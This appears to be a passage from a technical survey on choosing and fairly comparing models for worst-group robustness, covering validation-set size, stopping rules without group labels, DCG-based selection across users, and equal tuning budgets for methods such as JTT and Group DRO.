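Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues retuned JTT with smaller validation sets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the full set of 1,199 images, 84.0% with a fifth of it, 86.9% with a tenth and 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it was still 82.2% with a twentieth. About 119 labeled images (2.5% of the training set's size) were therefore enough on Waterbirds, and about 993 (0.6%) were enough on CelebA.

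These small sets contain very few examples of the worst group. If the Waterbirds validation set has the same mix as the test set, a tenth of it includes about 13 waterbirds on land and a twentieth about 7. With seven images, one more mistake lowers the group's measured accuracy by 14 points. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues had also narrowed the range of settings while developing JTT, presumably with the full validation sets. Someone starting on a new dataset would probably need more labels.

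*ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning algorithms that must do well on many groups at once, compares tuning by worst-group loss with tuning by total loss. Tuning by worst-group loss improved results on the worst group with 26,000 training points per run but was unreliable with 260. The paper suggests that total loss is often the safer choice when validation data are scarce. On a dataset like CelebA, following that advice could hurt the worst group, because the settings with the best average performance do poorly on blond men.

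### Choosing without group labels

Class labels are always available, so practitioners can at least check accuracy on each class. Yang and colleagues tested per-class accuracy as a rule for when to stop training, comparing it with an oracle that stops when worst-group accuracy is highest. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy two rules lost relative to the oracle, averaged over many training methods.

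| Dataset | Imbalanced classes | Loss, choosing by worst-class accuracy | Loss, choosing by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Yes | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMICNotes, clinical notes | Yes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | No | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | No | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| **Mean** | | **1.8** | **15.0** |

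Tuning for overall accuracy hurt worst-group accuracy least on the two datasets that Yang and colleagues don't describe as class-imbalanced. Worst-class accuracy probably works well on the other datasets because the worst group tends to belong to the rare class, as blond men do. It would be much less useful for detecting a reviewer whose reviews the model classifies poorly, because those reviews may be spread over all five star ratings.

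Error weighting can lose its advantage even with a good stopping rule. When Yang and colleagues used no group labels and selected models by worst-class accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy averaged 60.1% over 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. JTT did better than ordinary training on CheXpert (60.4% against 41.7%) but worse on CelebA (48.3% against 57.6%).

Worst-class accuracy is still in use. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* adopts it for comparisons without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) instead infers groups and measures accuracy on the worst inferred one. Its method runs in iterations and stops at the first one whose score $p$ falls clearly below the best so far, $p^*$:

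$$p < p^*-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the size of the worst group. If $p^*$ is 82% and the group has 100 examples, the score must fall by more than 7.5 points. Sampling noise alone will therefore rarely stop the process. On one dataset, UMNIST, the inferred score tracked true worst-group accuracy less well during training, but the selected model still reached 93.7% on the true worst group.

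### When validation groups differ from test groups

With product reviews, choosing by the worst validation user lets one person's reviews decide, although the model will later meet different people.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose spreading the decision over several badly served users with discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the search-engine score that also inspired their training method, DRU. They sort the validation groups from highest to lowest loss and add up the first $k$ losses with falling weights:

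$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{L_{(i)}}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $L_{(i)}$ is the loss of the $i$-th worst group, so a lower total is better. The example below uses error rates as losses and $k=3$.

| | Worst user | Second worst | Third worst | DCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | |
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 45% | 1.34 |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 70% | 1.54 |

Choosing by the worst user favors model B, while DCG favors model A, which does much better on the next two users.

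With many users, the weights fall so slowly that the worst user has little effect on the sum. If the sum covers the worst 10% of Amazon's 1,334 validation users, the worst user has only about 4% of the total weight. A second version therefore uses only the users at the 0th, 1st, 2nd and later percentiles. If it stops at the 10th percentile, the worst user has about 21% of the weight.

To test these rules, Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained 16 JTT models with different first-stage lengths and upweight factors. They ranked the models by each rule on the validation users and by worst-user accuracy on the test users. The table shows the distance between each rule's ranking and the test ranking, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences in rank, so lower is better.

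| Rule on validation users | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst user | 27.0 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Average accuracy | 27.0 | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| User at the 10th percentile | 23.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| DCG, worst 10% of users | 21.4 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| DCG, worst 50% of users | 24.0 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| DCG, percentiles up to 10 | 20.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| DCG, percentiles up to 50 | 24.0 | 15.0 | 12.2 |

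A random order of 16 models would have a distance of about 26, so on Amazon the worst validation user was no better a guide than chance. Ignoring ties, distances of 27.0 and 20.4 correspond to rank correlations of −0.07 and 0.39. With only 16 models, even a correlation of 0.39 could be due to chance. The rules differed less on IMDB and Yelp, and average accuracy did slightly better on Yelp than DCG with percentiles up to 10.

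Some of the disagreement probably comes from the test ranking, which depends on the worst of the test users. Worst-group accuracy can also produce ties. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that six of the 16 models (37.5%) had identical worst-group accuracy. DCG rarely produces ties, which helps when someone has to pick one model.

The test compares whole rankings, but a practitioner only needs the top-ranked model to be good. On Amazon, under a second measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, ranking models by the user at the 10th percentile worked best, scoring 0.88 against 0.86 for DCG with percentiles up to 10. The candidates were also all JTT models, so the test doesn't show whether DCG can choose fairly between JTT and another method.

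In the synthetic experiment with hidden signals, Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose the models using DCG with percentiles up to 10. DCG's weights fall with rank in the same way as DRU's, so this selection rule may suit DRU better than its competitors. Repeating the selection with average or worst-group accuracy would show whether the order of the methods depends on the selection rule.

A separate study, *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025), supports averaging over several bad groups, though not specifically for new groups. Its images were made so that each class usually appears in one artistic style. With $K$ classes and $K$ styles, there are $K^2$ groups. On texture images with 16 or more groups, tuning by mean accuracy on the three worst validation groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than tuning by the single worst. With 64 groups, even plain accuracy was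 a slightly better guide than the single worst group. Mussard and colleagues attribute this to worst-group scores that are often noisy or close to zero, and so provide little guidance for the search.

Each of their results averages 50 runs, so the evidence is stronger than that from the 16 JTT models. But they tested only group balancing by discarding examples, and they used the same groups for validation and testing.

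### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison should give every method the same group labels for the same purposes. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method by worst-group accuracy, including those designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally but doesn't show how they would perform without any group labels.

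The comparison also depends on whether a method uses validation labels to fit a model or only to choose one. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a network's features fixed and refitted its last layer on group-balanced data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images, which include more of the rare birds. On CelebA the gap was only 1.8 points. JTT uses validation labels only for tuning, so it is at a disadvantage against methods that also train on them.

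For the Waterbirds results, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues searched three combinations of learning rate and L2 penalty for ordinary training. For JTT, they combined these with three first-stage lengths and three upweight factors, giving up to 27 settings. Suppose worst-group accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the settings were independent draws from a normal distribution and the best was always chosen, the best of three would be about 2.5 points above the mean and the best of 27 about 6. The larger search alone would then give JTT an advantage of about 3.5 points.

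When Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget, JTT barely beat ordinary training. An equal number of trials may still be too few for methods that are sensitive to their settings. On CelebA, JTT's five best combinations of settings spanned 5.8 points, compared with 0.8 for Group DRO, so a smaller budget would probably have hurt JTT more.

In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' experiments on real reviews, the best DRU result came from trying 16 combinations of version and cutoff, compared with nine combinations for JTT and one step size for Group DRO. Comparing whole-group with errors-only weighting is fairer because both versions had the same four cutoffs and labels.

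A comparison should use the same selection rule for every method and apply it to each model in its final form. Wang and colleagues trained four variants of their method on Waterbirds whose worst-group accuracies differed by up to 12.2 points. After they refitted the last layer of each, the range was 1.25 points and the order had changed, so choosing a variant before the refit could have meant discarding a good model.

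Each method should be run with the same number of random seeds, and with enough of them to detect the difference being measured. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.6 points with three runs each and 0.9 with ten. Wang and colleagues found that moving from three seeds to ten changed their means on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments by at most 0.62 points. On colored digits, the standard deviation between runs was 5.5 points, so three runs there would give little evidence about a small lead.

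Yang and colleagues picked the best of 16 random trials for each method and then ran that setting with three seeds. The variation across those three runs doesn't reflect the luck involved in choosing the setting. Repeating the whole search with new seeds would show how often a different setting comes out best, but it would take much more compute.
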